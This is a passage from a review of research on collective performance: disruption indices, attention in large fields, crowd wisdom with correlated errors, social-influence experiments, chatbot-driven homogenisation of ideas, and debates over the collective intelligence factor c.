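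The index became controversial in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used it to argue that science as a whole was becoming less disruptive. According to *Pandora's Box* (2023), a short summary of their work, they analysed 25 million papers and 3.9 million patents and checked the result in four other databases.

Alexander Petersen and colleagues objected that reference lists have grown longer, which automatically lowers the index. In the example above, suppose that 3 of the 6 papers citing only the new paper each add a courtesy reference to an older one. D falls from 0.2 to −0.1, although opinions of the new paper have not changed. Petersen's group argued that longer reference lists also distort comparisons of team size, since teams have grown over the same period. In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that databases contain many papers with no recorded references,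 often because of missing data. Any such paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it is cited. These errors are more common among older papers, so they create an apparent decline. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that disruption still fell substantially when they used their critics' preferred data and excluded papers with no recorded references.

The missing references therefore do not seem to explain the whole decline, but longer reference lists make it hard to tell how much of it is real. The finding about team size is more reliable where it compares papers from the same period.

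### Attention in large fields

Disruption might also decline because researchers in large fields give new ideas too little attention. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects and proposed two reasons. Readers with too much to read rely on famous papers to make sense of new ones, so authors present their work as an extension of those papers. And when many new ideas appear at once, each may attract a few readers without becoming known across the field.

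The citation data fit this account. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 5.7 per cent. The ranking of the top 50 papers was also more stable in larger fields. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. Papers that reached the top 0.1 per cent typically took nine years to do so in small fields and less than one year in the largest.

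Chu and Evans also found that a smaller proportion of papers were disruptive in large fields than in small ones. But multiplying their percentages by field size suggests that large fields produce more disruptive papers in total.

| Papers in the field that year | Share with D above 0 | Number | Share among the most disruptive 5% | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 490 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 2,700 | 3.6% | 360 |
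| 100,000 | 13% | 13,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

A field that publishes a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. This scaling is strongly sublinear, with an exponent of about 0.6 over the first tenfold increase and 0.2 over the second, but the number of disruptive papers does not fall. The economist Pierre Azoulay similarly said of the 2023 study, in Axios' *What's slowing down disruptive science* (2023), that the absolute number of disruptive works was not falling even though their proportion had dropped drastically.

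New papers still get noticed. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) reports that, across disciplines, 91 per cent of the papers it counted received their first citation within two years, and that average early citations have risen even as the number of papers has grown exponentially. Longer reference lists alone would produce that rise, since they increase the total number of citations. These results also do not contradict the finding about the top 50, because an early citation is much easier to get than a lasting place among a field's central works.

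Field size may not be the cause of these patterns, because large fields are often old ones. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans could not rule out that a small field explores several directions, settles on a productive set of central papers and only then grows. But they did find an effect of size beyond that of time. Established researchers also cited the famous papers more often in years when their field published more, which a change in who was doing the research cannot explain.

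### Harder problems or costlier coordination

If progress has slowed because the remaining problems are harder, a researcher working alone, without reading anyone else's papers, would also make less progress than a predecessor did. If it has slowed because of coordination, the same people would solve more problems in a smaller or better organised community. Fields usually grow as they mature, so the overall slowdown fits both explanations. The burden of knowledge involves elements of each, since researchers take longer to learn a field and then have to coordinate with other specialists.

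The best evidence would come from events that change a research community without changing its problems. One such event was the collapse of the Soviet Union, after which many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States, while the theorems left to prove were no harder than before. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that American mathematicians working on the same topics as the newcomers then published less, and saw no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total output of mathematics. That looks like a limit on scale, though the cause may have been a shortage of jobs and journal space rather than coordination costs.

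Azoulay and colleagues studied the opposite change, the early deaths of eminent life scientists. After a scientist died, people who had never worked with them published more in that field, and these additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The deaths did not make the biology easier, so the way the fields were organised had probably been keeping some good work out.

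Coordination costs are therefore real, but they seem too small to explain the chip figures. In the study of 201 software projects described earlier, each doubling of a team cut output per person by about 13 to 21 per cent. At that rate, an 18-fold increase, or slightly more than four doublings, would leave each person producing 37 to 56 per cent as much. Coordination losses would then account for roughly a two- to threefold increase in the people needed for chip research, and harder problems would have to account for the remaining factor of seven to ten. Software teams may be a poor guide to an industry spread over many competing firms, where people also duplicate each other's work. But coordination losses would have to be far steeper than in software to account for most of the 18-fold increase.

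## Crowd judgement when opinions are correlated, 2004 to 2026

People who each write down an estimate, as Galton's competitors did, barely need to coordinate, so averaging their estimates looks like the easiest way to benefit from very large numbers of people. The journalist James Surowiecki popularised the idea in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), but he thought crowds were wise only under certain conditions. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, list these as diverse opinions, independent opinions, specialised knowledge and a way to combine people's opinions.

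Whether a larger crowd judges better depends most on whether its members' judgements are independent. People who have never met can still make the same mistakes, for example because they read the same news or went to similar schools. Their errors are then correlated, so averaging does not cancel them.

### How correlation limits a crowd

Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the summed errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

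σ²(r + (1−r)/n).

Each person's error in effect has a shared part, with variance rσ², and a private part, with variance (1−r)σ². Averaging over more people shrinks the private part but not the shared part.

If m people made fully independent errors, their average would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective crowd size:

m = n/(1 + (n−1)r).

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
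|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a hundred guesses is about as accurate as the average of nine independent ones, and no crowd can do better than ten independent people. A correlation that small would be easy to overlook. If the errors of Galton's 787 competitors had been correlated to that extent, their average would typically have missed the ox's weight by about 20 pounds instead of two.

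Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same formula to committees that assess candidates. Adding 900 similar people to a crowd of 100 with a correlation of 0.1 would raise its effective size from 9.2 to 9.9. Keeping the crowd at 100 but halving the correlation would raise it to about 17.

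The formula also assumes that people are right on average over many questions. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) allows people to be biased as well as correlated. If everyone tends to overestimate by b, this adds b² to the crowd's average squared error, however many people join.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The political scientist and economist Scott Page gave the name "diversity prediction theorem" to an identity that statisticians already knew:

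squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of the estimates.

Page called the variance of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from their mean, diversity. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 105 and 120. Their mean is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The guesses differ from their mean by 15, 0 and 15, so the diversity is 150. The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity, 175 − 150 = 25.

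The crowd's squared error can therefore never be larger than the average squared error of its members. But adding diversity does not always make a crowd more accurate. If the third person guesses 150 instead of 120, diversity rises from 150 to 650, but the average individual squared error rises more, from 175 to 875, so the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to 225.

Real forecasts seem closer to this second case. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) found that crowds whose forecasts varied more had larger errors. The crowd beat every one of its members in less than 2 per cent of forecasts, and beat most of them in less than 70 per cent. In the terms used earlier, a weak group advantage is guaranteed when accuracy is measured by squared error, but a strong one is rare.

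If the original three people see each other's guesses and change theirs to 100, 105 and 110, their mean is still 105, so the crowd's estimate is no more accurate. But average individual error has fallen from 175 to about 42. Whether sharing guesses helped depends on whether one cares about the accuracy of the crowd or of its members, and much of the later dispute over social influence is about which of these to measure.

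### Seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how people change their estimates when they learn what others think. They recruited 144 students in Zurich and split them into 12 sessions of 12. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders were registered there in 2006. The students gave five successive estimates for each question and earned money for every estimate within 40 per cent of the truth, with more for closer ones. After each round, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and nothing about each other's answers on the remaining two.

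The arithmetic mean was misleading even for the first estimates, which nobody had influenced. The mean estimate for the murders was 838, and the true number was 198. Most people had guessed too low, but a few very high guesses pulled up the mean. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which was 174. It averages the logarithms of the guesses, which gives very high ones less weight.

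When students could see other people's estimates, their own converged and they became more confident, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, which made the range a worse guide to where the answer lay.

Despite the paper's title, these crowds did not become less accurate on average. Lorenz and colleagues reported that the groups' distance from the truth decreased slightly, especially in groups that saw the average, although Mavrodiev and colleagues later wrote that it had increased. Lorenz and colleagues suggested that the improvement was partly luck. The typical guess was too low, but a few very high guesses had inflated the average that students saw, so students who moved towards it usually moved closer to the truth.

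Farrell (2011) pointed out in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* that individual students' estimates had improved. The original team answered in *Reply to Farrell* that this was unsurprising because, by the diversity prediction theorem, individual error has to fall if the crowd's error stays constant while its diversity falls. They were concerned about an outsider who consults a team of experts, hears a range of confident opinions and concludes that the truth must lie in between. If the experts have already influenced each other, the truth may be near the edge of that range or outside it.

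Both sides were right about the data. Seeing the other answers helped the students. An outsider does lose something, but could avoid the loss by collecting everyone's estimates before any discussion.

### When people answer one after another

Lorenz's students all gave a private estimate first, but on many websites and in many meetings, people learn what others think before forming their own opinions. A simple model shows how much difference this can make. Suppose each person, judging alone, is right 60 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers. The first two people vote independently. If they agree, everyone after them copies their answer. If they disagree, the process restarts with the next two people.

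If two people are each right 60 per cent of the time, both are right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16, so the crowd copies the right answer 0.36/0.52, or 69 per cent, of the time. Copying raises almost everyone's accuracy from 60 to 69 per cent, but a majority of 101 independent voters would have been right 98 per cent of the time. People who join the queue later add no information because they repeat the same two votes.

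Frey and van de Rijt, in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision-Making*, found a milder version of this pattern in the laboratory. According to EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-option questions. On the 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone, the majority was right 179 times out of 200 in independent groups and 160 times in groups whose members could see the running vote. The independent groups did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other, even though seeing earlier votes made individuals more accurate.

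In a second experiment, online groups of 100 eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on hard questions showed no tendency to correct themselves.

Influence had the opposite effect on questions that most people got wrong. In the groups of 100, independent majorities were right on 9 per cent of these questions, while groups that could see earlier votes were right on 30 per cent. The jury theorem predicts the poor result for independent voters. Copying improves results on these questions because it makes the outcome depend more on who happens to vote first. Frey and van de Rijt designed the experiments for the easier questions, so this result rests on less data.

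Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, from dog breeds to election outcomes. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the rest. When people answered without influence from others, the crowd did better than about 66 per cent of individuals on a typical numerical question and 60 per cent on a typical multiple-choice one. Over a set of 20 questions on one subject, it did better than about 86 per cent. Most people who beat the crowd on one question did worse on the next, while the crowd was consistently fairly good.

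Showing some participants the crowd's current answer before they gave their own lowered the crowd's rank by about three percentage points on both kinds of question. If the first three people, who saw no one else's answers, happened to give poor ones, the crowd did not recover. Showing people the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident people, did not significantly change the crowd's rank.

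The crowd did not do worse on every measure, though. When people saw its current answer, the share of multiple-choice questions it got right fell from 72 to 67 per cent, but its average relative error on numerical questions also fell, from 0.22 to 0.19. Seeing the consensus therefore seems to have lowered the crowd's rank on numerical questions while reducing its average error, possibly by preventing some very large errors.

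### When influence improves the crowd

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported that social influence could make the crowd as a whole more accurate. The study is also a chapter of Becker (2018), *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*. Its 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal. Some worked alone. Others were placed in networks of 40 people, where they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and could revise their own answer twice. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of connections, while one person in a centralised network had far more than the rest.

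In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43 per cent, much as it had in Zurich. Average individual error fell by 23 per cent. But the error of the group's mean also fell, by 10 per cent, and the error of its median fell by 12 per cent.

The crowd improved because people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to change them less. If everyone had moved the same fraction of the way towards the mean, the mean would have stayed the same. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 110 and 150, for a mean of 120. If the first person keeps their estimate and the others move halfway to the mean, the new estimates are 100, 115 and 135, and the mean falls to about 117. The accurate person gains weight in the mean even though nobody knows who that person is.

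In the centralised networks, the crowd became more accurate when the central person's estimate would pull it towards the truth, and less accurate when that estimate would pull it away.

Becker's next experiment, on financial forecasts, did not reproduce the improvement in the mean. Individuals became more accurate, but the group's average hardly changed. Becker noted that the effect might have been too small to detect, and had made the same criticism of Lorenz's experiment. The gain for individuals is therefore much better established than the gain for the crowd.

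Social influence can make individuals more accurate even when they hear only from people like themselves. In two web experiments described on MindBlog (2019), people answered factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to err in different directions. Seeing estimates from others in their own party made people more accurate and narrowed the gap between the two parties' answers.

### Why the experiments disagree

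Nearly every experiment found that individuals became more accurate, so some of the disagreement disappears when individual accuracy is separated from crowd accuracy. The results also depend on whether people record their opinions before seeing anyone else's. In Becker's experiments everyone did, so all the private information entered the discussion. In Frey and van de Rijt's experiments, early votes could stop later voters from contributing what they knew.

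The remaining disagreement concerns numerical estimates that people revise. Mavrodiev and colleagues modelled Lorenz's experiment and concluded that the effect of influence depends on the crowd's initial estimates, so it makes no sense to ask whether influence is good or bad in general. When a few very high guesses pull the mean above most people's estimates, people who see the mean raise their own. This helps if the typical guess was too low and hurts if it was already high enough.

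Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) combined this point with Becker's point about networks in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that centralised influence did better when first estimates had a long tail of very high guesses, as most did, while decentralised influence did better when estimates were spread more evenly.

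Giving one person extra weight can improve a crowd's estimate even when nobody knows whether that person is a good judge. Suppose the true number is 198, nine people guess 150 and a tenth guesses 3,000. The mean is 435. If one randomly chosen person gets a third of the total weight and the mean gets the other two-thirds, the result has a 90% chance of being 340, which is closer to the truth, and a 10% chance of being 1,290, which is much worse. Centralised influence therefore usually beats the mean in this example, but its average squared error is larger. The median, 150, is closer than any of these and gives nobody special influence.

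The result is therefore more an argument against using a plain mean on skewed guesses than an argument for powerful individuals. It still weakens the general case for decentralised networks. Centola concluded in *The network science of collective intelligence* (2022) that reducing centralisation is the most reliable way for communication to improve crowd judgement, while Almaatouq and colleagues found no support for always preferring decentralised networks, whatever the task. The two views agree on questions where people's guesses are roughly symmetrical.

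### Why a small majority can beat a large one

Large crowds can also do worse than small ones even when their members don't influence each other. *The wisdom of (smaller) crowds* (2016) describes a mathematical model by Mirta Galesic and colleagues of groups that answer mostly easy questions and a few hard ones by majority vote. In the model, groups of about five to seven were likely to do better than larger groups or individuals.

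The jury theorem explains why. Suppose 80 per cent of questions are easy and 20 per cent are misleading. Each voter is right 90 per cent of the time on the easy questions but only 40 per cent of the time on the misleading ones.

| Voters | Right on easy questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
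| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 85.6% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 2.1% | 80.4% |

Five voters already get nearly all the easy questions right, so more voters add very little there. On the misleading questions, extra voters only make the group less accurate. As a result, a committee of 101 is barely better than one person. This depends on there being some questions that people get wrong more than half the time. If voters were merely guessing on the hard questions, a larger group would never do worse.

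These voters decide separately, but their errors are correlated because they tend to be wrong on the same questions. In this example the correlation between two voters is 0.25, so the effective crowd size is at most four.

For majority votes, however, effective crowd size can be misleading. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers a crowd that sometimes copies a single answer and otherwise votes independently. If everyone copies one person on a quarter of the questions, and each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, the average accuracy and the correlation are the same as in the table. But a majority of 101 voters is right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent in the table. The correlation is enough to work out the variance of an average, but not how often a majority will be right. That also depends on whether shared mistakes are concentrated on questions where most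 people are wrong.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to collect opinions before people discuss them. That prevents copying but doesn't remove errors people already share, which choosing people with different backgrounds can help reduce. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.2 between people with the same training and zero between people with different training. A hundred people with the same training then have an effective size of about 4.8, while a hundred split evenly between two kinds of training have an effective size of about 9.3.

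Another approach is to give more weight to people with good records, which works only if skill persists from one question to the next. In the experiment by Simoiu and colleagues, some people were consistently good at estimating the populations of countries, and a strong performer could regularly beat the crowd. Hardly anyone was consistently good at guessing retail prices, so past accuracy would have been little help in choosing whose estimates to weight more.

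Selecting the best people can also make the average less accurate if they think alike. Suppose 100 ordinary judges typically miss by 20 units, with errors correlated at 0.1, while the five best typically miss by 15, with errors correlated at 0.4. The average of the hundred will typically miss by 6.6 units, and the average of the five by 10.8. David Budescu and Eva Chen addressed this in 2014 by weighting people according to how much less accurate the crowd would have been in the past without them. Someone who is accurate but always agrees with everyone else gets little extra weight.

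Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, proposed using the estimates of the people who change their answers least after seeing those of others. This method requires no record of past accuracy, and it fits Becker's finding that accurate people revise their estimates less. But resistance to influence is only a rough indicator of knowledge, and Becker noted that on questions with two options, confidence correlates with accuracy only if common knowledge favours the correct answer.

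In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for questions where common knowledge is wrong. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65 per cent say yes. Most of them expect nearly everyone to agree, and the people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to say yes. If people predict on average that 75 per cent will say yes, then "no" is surprisingly popular, at 35 per cent against an expected 25, and the method correctly picks it.

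Prelec and colleagues reported that their method produced about 21 per cent fewer errors than simple majority voting. It can recover the right answer when a well-informed minority knows it, but not when nobody does. It also requires people to judge what others believe. Simoiu and colleagues reviewed earlier work and concluded that simple averages and majority votes often do about as well as more complicated methods, including this one.

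Prediction markets give people a financial reason to correct the crowd. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60 per cent. Someone who knows better can profit by trading against the majority, and can bet more when more certain. But traders see the price and may follow it, and a market with few traders can easily be wrong. Markets also need questions with answers people can eventually check, which rules out many of the decisions organisations face.

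Prediction markets may be only slightly more accurate than simpler methods. In 2010, Sharad Goel and colleagues found that the betting market for American professional football was only about 1 per cent more accurate than an opinion poll. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues later compared markets with polls in a geopolitical forecasting tournament with more than 2,400 participants. The market beat a simple average of the polled forecasts, but the polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for typical over- or underconfidence. Polls can therefore work at least as well as a market, though someone has to keep the records and choose the weights.

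### When everyone asks the same chatbot

Most of these remedies rely on people knowing different things or making different mistakes. Chatbots could reduce those differences, because millions of people can now ask the same system the same question. The clearest evidence comes from creative work. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who could use AI-generated ideas produced stories that readers liked better but that were more alike. In 2025, Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments in which people came up with ideas, and found that those using ChatGPT produced less varied ones. Asked to invent a toy involving a brick and a fan, nine people separately named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

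Writing style may converge too. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha reported in 2025 that AI writing suggestions made essays by Indian participants more like those by Americans.

More similar stories are a loss if the aim is to have many different stories. More similar estimates could be a loss or a gain, because the chatbot may also make each person more accurate. Suppose people working alone make independent errors and typically miss by 20 units, the chatbot typically misses by 10, and everyone moves their estimate halfway to the chatbot's. Each person then typically misses by about 11 units instead of 20. But their errors now have a correlation of 0.2, and the average of a hundred people's estimates typically misses by 5.1 units instead of 2.

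With more realistic assumptions, the harm can disappear. If people's errors already had a correlation of 0.1, their average would be off by 6.6 units without the chatbot and 6.0 with it, because the chatbot replaces part of their shared error with a smaller one. This assumes that the chatbot's errors are unrelated to theirs, which is doubtful because it was trained on human writing. If it tends to make the same errors as its users, the crowd's average will improve less or may get worse.

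In the most relevant experiment, published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people make forecasts, some with the help of a chatbot. This help improved individual accuracy by roughly a quarter, and the data did not consistently show that it made the crowd's combined forecasts worse by reducing the diversity of individual forecasts. The study covered only a handful of questions, so it could easily have missed a shared error that appears on one question in twenty. Recording each person's forecast before and after they consult the chatbot would show how much of their agreement came from it.

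## The collective intelligence factor and its replications, 2010 to 2025

Most of the experiments described so far gave groups a single kind of task, such as pulling a rope, listing ideas or guessing a number. They don't show whether a group that does one kind of work well will do other kinds well. This matters to anyone deciding whether to keep a good team together for its next project. It also bears on collective superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition requires high performance across many general domains. Since 2010, psychologists have given groups sets of varied tasks, much like IQ tests for individuals, and have disagreed about whether the scores reveal a general ability.

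### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on most others. A student with high marks in mathematics, for example, usually also had high marks in languages and music. This result was not guaranteed, because each subject might have needed its own talent, or time spent on one might have left less for the others.

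Factor analysis summarises the correlations between every pair of tests by looking for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could account for them. If nearly all the correlations are positive, a single factor may be enough. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores, and psychologists call it g, for general intelligence. But several different causes could produce the same factor, because a factor is only a summary of correlations.

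It is easy to read too much into the percentage. Suppose there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation, r. The first factor's share of the variance, as researchers usually report it, is

share = (1 + (k−1)r)/k.

| Number of tests | Share if r = 0 | Share if r = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% |
| 10 | 10% | 35% |
| 20 | 5% | 32% |

With only three tests, the first factor accounts for a third of the variance even if the tests have nothing in common. A share of 40 per cent is therefore much stronger evidence of a general ability with ten tests than with three.

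### The 2010 study

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, applied this method to 699 people in 192 groups. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours together solving visual puzzles, brainstorming, making moral judgements, planning a shopping trip and typing a text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance and the second for 18 per cent. In the second study, of 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44 per cent. The researchers called the first factor c, for collective intelligence.

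For five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28, the formula gives a share of 42 per cent, so the 43 per cent figure adds little information beyond the average correlation. A stricter calculation in the same paper, which counts only variance that the tasks share, gives 31 per cent for the first study and 35 per cent for the second. With a correlation of 0.28, a group's score on one task accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance in scores on another.

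The researchers then gave the groups a more complex task to check whether c predicted performance outside the test. In the first study, the groups played draughts against a computer, and c correlated with their results at 0.52. With 40 groups, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.7. In the second study, the groups designed a building under strict rules, and the correlation was 0.28.

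Having smart members did not seem to make a group smart, and this result attracted the most attention. Across both studies, c correlated at only 0.15 with members' average IQ and 0.19 with the highest IQ in the group. On the design task, IQ correlated at 0.33 with the results of people working alone, but a group's average IQ correlated at only 0.18 with its results, which was not statistically significant.

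That drop could occur even if IQ matters as much in groups as it does for individuals. When researchers form groups at random, clever and less clever members partly cancel out, so groups differ less in average IQ than individuals do. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of groups of four have a standard deviation of 7.5. If each extra point of average IQ helps a group as much as a point of IQ helps a person working alone, and everything else varies as much between groups as between individuals, the correlation would fall from 0.33 to about 0.17, almost exactly what Woolley and colleagues found. Four exceptionally able people might do far better together than four average ones, but random assignment hardly ever produces such a group.

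Three other measures predicted c. One was a group's average score on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of social perceptiveness (a correlation of 0.26). People taking the test look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. In groups that wore electronic badges recording who was speaking, c was lower where a few people dominated the conversation (a correlation of −0.41 with the variance in speaking turns). Groups with a larger share of women had higher c (a correlation of 0.23), apparently in large part because the women scored better on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

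The study did not manipulate any of these, so it cannot show that making people take turns would make a group smarter. Groups that are already doing well might have more members with something useful to say. The difference between the correlations for social perceptiveness (0.26) and average IQ (0.15) is small enough to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

### Challenges from 2011 to 2017

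Woodley and Bell suggested in 2011 that c might largely reflect the members' personalities rather than intelligence, according to the literature review *Collective Intelligence in Humans* (2012). A group of cooperative, conscientious people might do fairly well at everything without being especially clever.

Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, then failed to find the factor. They described the study in LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017). In it, 86 groups of three to five people worked through four tasks using text chat. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, and no single factor emerged from any combination of three or more tasks. When 91 other people did the same tasks alone, a factor did emerge and correlated with a standard intelligence test, which makes badly chosen tasks a less likely explanation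 for the groups' result.

Members of the original team had already reported the factor in groups that used text chat, which is evidence against Barlow and Dennis's conclusion that c is the ability to work well face to face. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, their 2014 study, compared 36 such groups with 32 that talked in person and found a first factor of the usual size in both. The eyes test predicted c about equally well in both, even though people typing to each other cannot see each other's eyes. Text chat alone therefore does not explain why Barlow and Dennis did not find the factor. The two teams also used different sets of tasks, which might explain it.

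Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found a general factor, but concluded that it mostly reflected the members' own intelligence. In three studies with 106 groups in total, published online in 2016, they estimated that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Turn-taking, social perceptiveness and the share of women showed no significant relationship with group scores.

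The 80 per cent estimate is far above the 2010 result, in which a correlation of 0.15 implies about 2 per cent. Part of the gap is probably statistical, because Bates and Gupta related IQ to the underlying factor, which removes some of the measurement error in raw scores. Their tasks also resembled ordinary IQ tests. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) note in *g versus c* that some of these tasks correlated very strongly with each other, up to 0.80 for two word puzzles. Groups with able members can be expected to do well on a test that consists mainly of problems one able person can solve. The 80 per cent figure should not be applied to negotiation or planning, and with so few groups it is a rough estimate even for puzzles.

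In *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (2017), Crede and Howardson questioned whether the correlations between tasks were meaningful. They re-examined six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many tasks. They also argued that groups making very little effort could have inflated the correlations.

A few groups that give up would be enough to make scores on different tasks correlate. Suppose 40 groups do several tasks and their scores on different tasks are unrelated, except that two groups give up and score three standard deviations below the rest on everything. The average correlation between tasks would then be about 0.3, slightly more than in the 2010 study. Some scores in that study were very low. The worst group on the visual puzzles was 3.0 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst on the shopping task was 2.9 below, although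 it is not clear from the published figures whether this was the same group. Dropping the lowest scores would not settle whether groups giving up caused the correlation, because it would also remove groups that tried hard and were bad at everything.

Crede and Howardson were also concerned that group scores depend on individual members, who bring the same abilities to every task. In simulations, allowing for this removed most of the variance that the tasks had in common. Rowe and colleagues took the criticism seriously but thought it went too far, because tests of individual intelligence can look just as weak. By one measure of how well a factor accounts for scores on its tests, c averaged 30 per cent across eight samples, well below a commonly recommended minimum of 50 per cent. The figure for g was also only 30 per cent when 85 students took an established individual IQ test.

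### Two meta-analyses in 2021

Members of the original team replied to Crede and Howardson in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018), and then published a much larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021). The analysis combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27, ranging from 0.12 to 0.50, and the first factor accounted for about 44 per cent of the variance. With a sample this large, it is very unlikely that the 2010 correlations were chance results from a small sample.

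The main objection is that all 22 studies were the team's own. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, point out that about half were unpublished, and that the analysis covered only studies using the team's online test and left out other researchers' published work, most of which had reached different conclusions. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that groups perform fairly consistently on this set of tasks, but much weaker evidence that they would do so on tasks someone else had chosen.

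Riedl and colleagues also found that how well members collaborated was the best predictor of c, followed by individual skill and then the composition of the group. Skill therefore ranked ahead of the share of women, which had drawn so much interest in 2010. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), collaboration was about twice as important as skill. This comparison favours collaboration, however, because researchers can only observe it while the group is working, whereas members already have their skills when they join. A measure taken during a performance usually predicts it better than one taken beforehand.

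Rowe and colleagues had searched more widely in their review of the same year and found 19 samples, 12 of them from Woolley's team or its collaborators. All of that team's attempts to replicate the factor succeeded, while all seven independent attempts failed partly or completely. Among the partial failures, Bates and Gupta found one factor but did not find it distinct from IQ, as the original criteria required. The pattern could reflect bias, or it could arise because the original team kept using similar tasks while others did not. But a factor that appears only with certain tasks is not very general.

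The review also shows that the percentage of variance explained by the first factor is not very informative by itself. The average across the studies was 43 per cent, the same as in the 2010 study. By the review's count, it was 42 per cent even in Barlow and Dennis's online groups, where half the correlations between tasks were negative.

Rowe and colleagues then asked whether c predicted performance on tasks outside the test. Across eight samples with 857 groups, the average correlation was 0.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.40. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that the group with the higher c will do better in about 58 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. That advantage over chance is too small to justify choosing a team on its c score alone. Seven of the eight samples came from Woolley's team.

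Members' average IQ was an even weaker predictor than c, with a correlation of 0.06 across five samples. But three earlier meta-analyses, which covered many more studies of working and laboratory groups, had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at about 0.28. The low figure may therefore be due more to these five samples than to intelligence itself. Rowe and colleagues calculated that about 80 per cent of the studies had too few groups to detect correlations of this size reliably.

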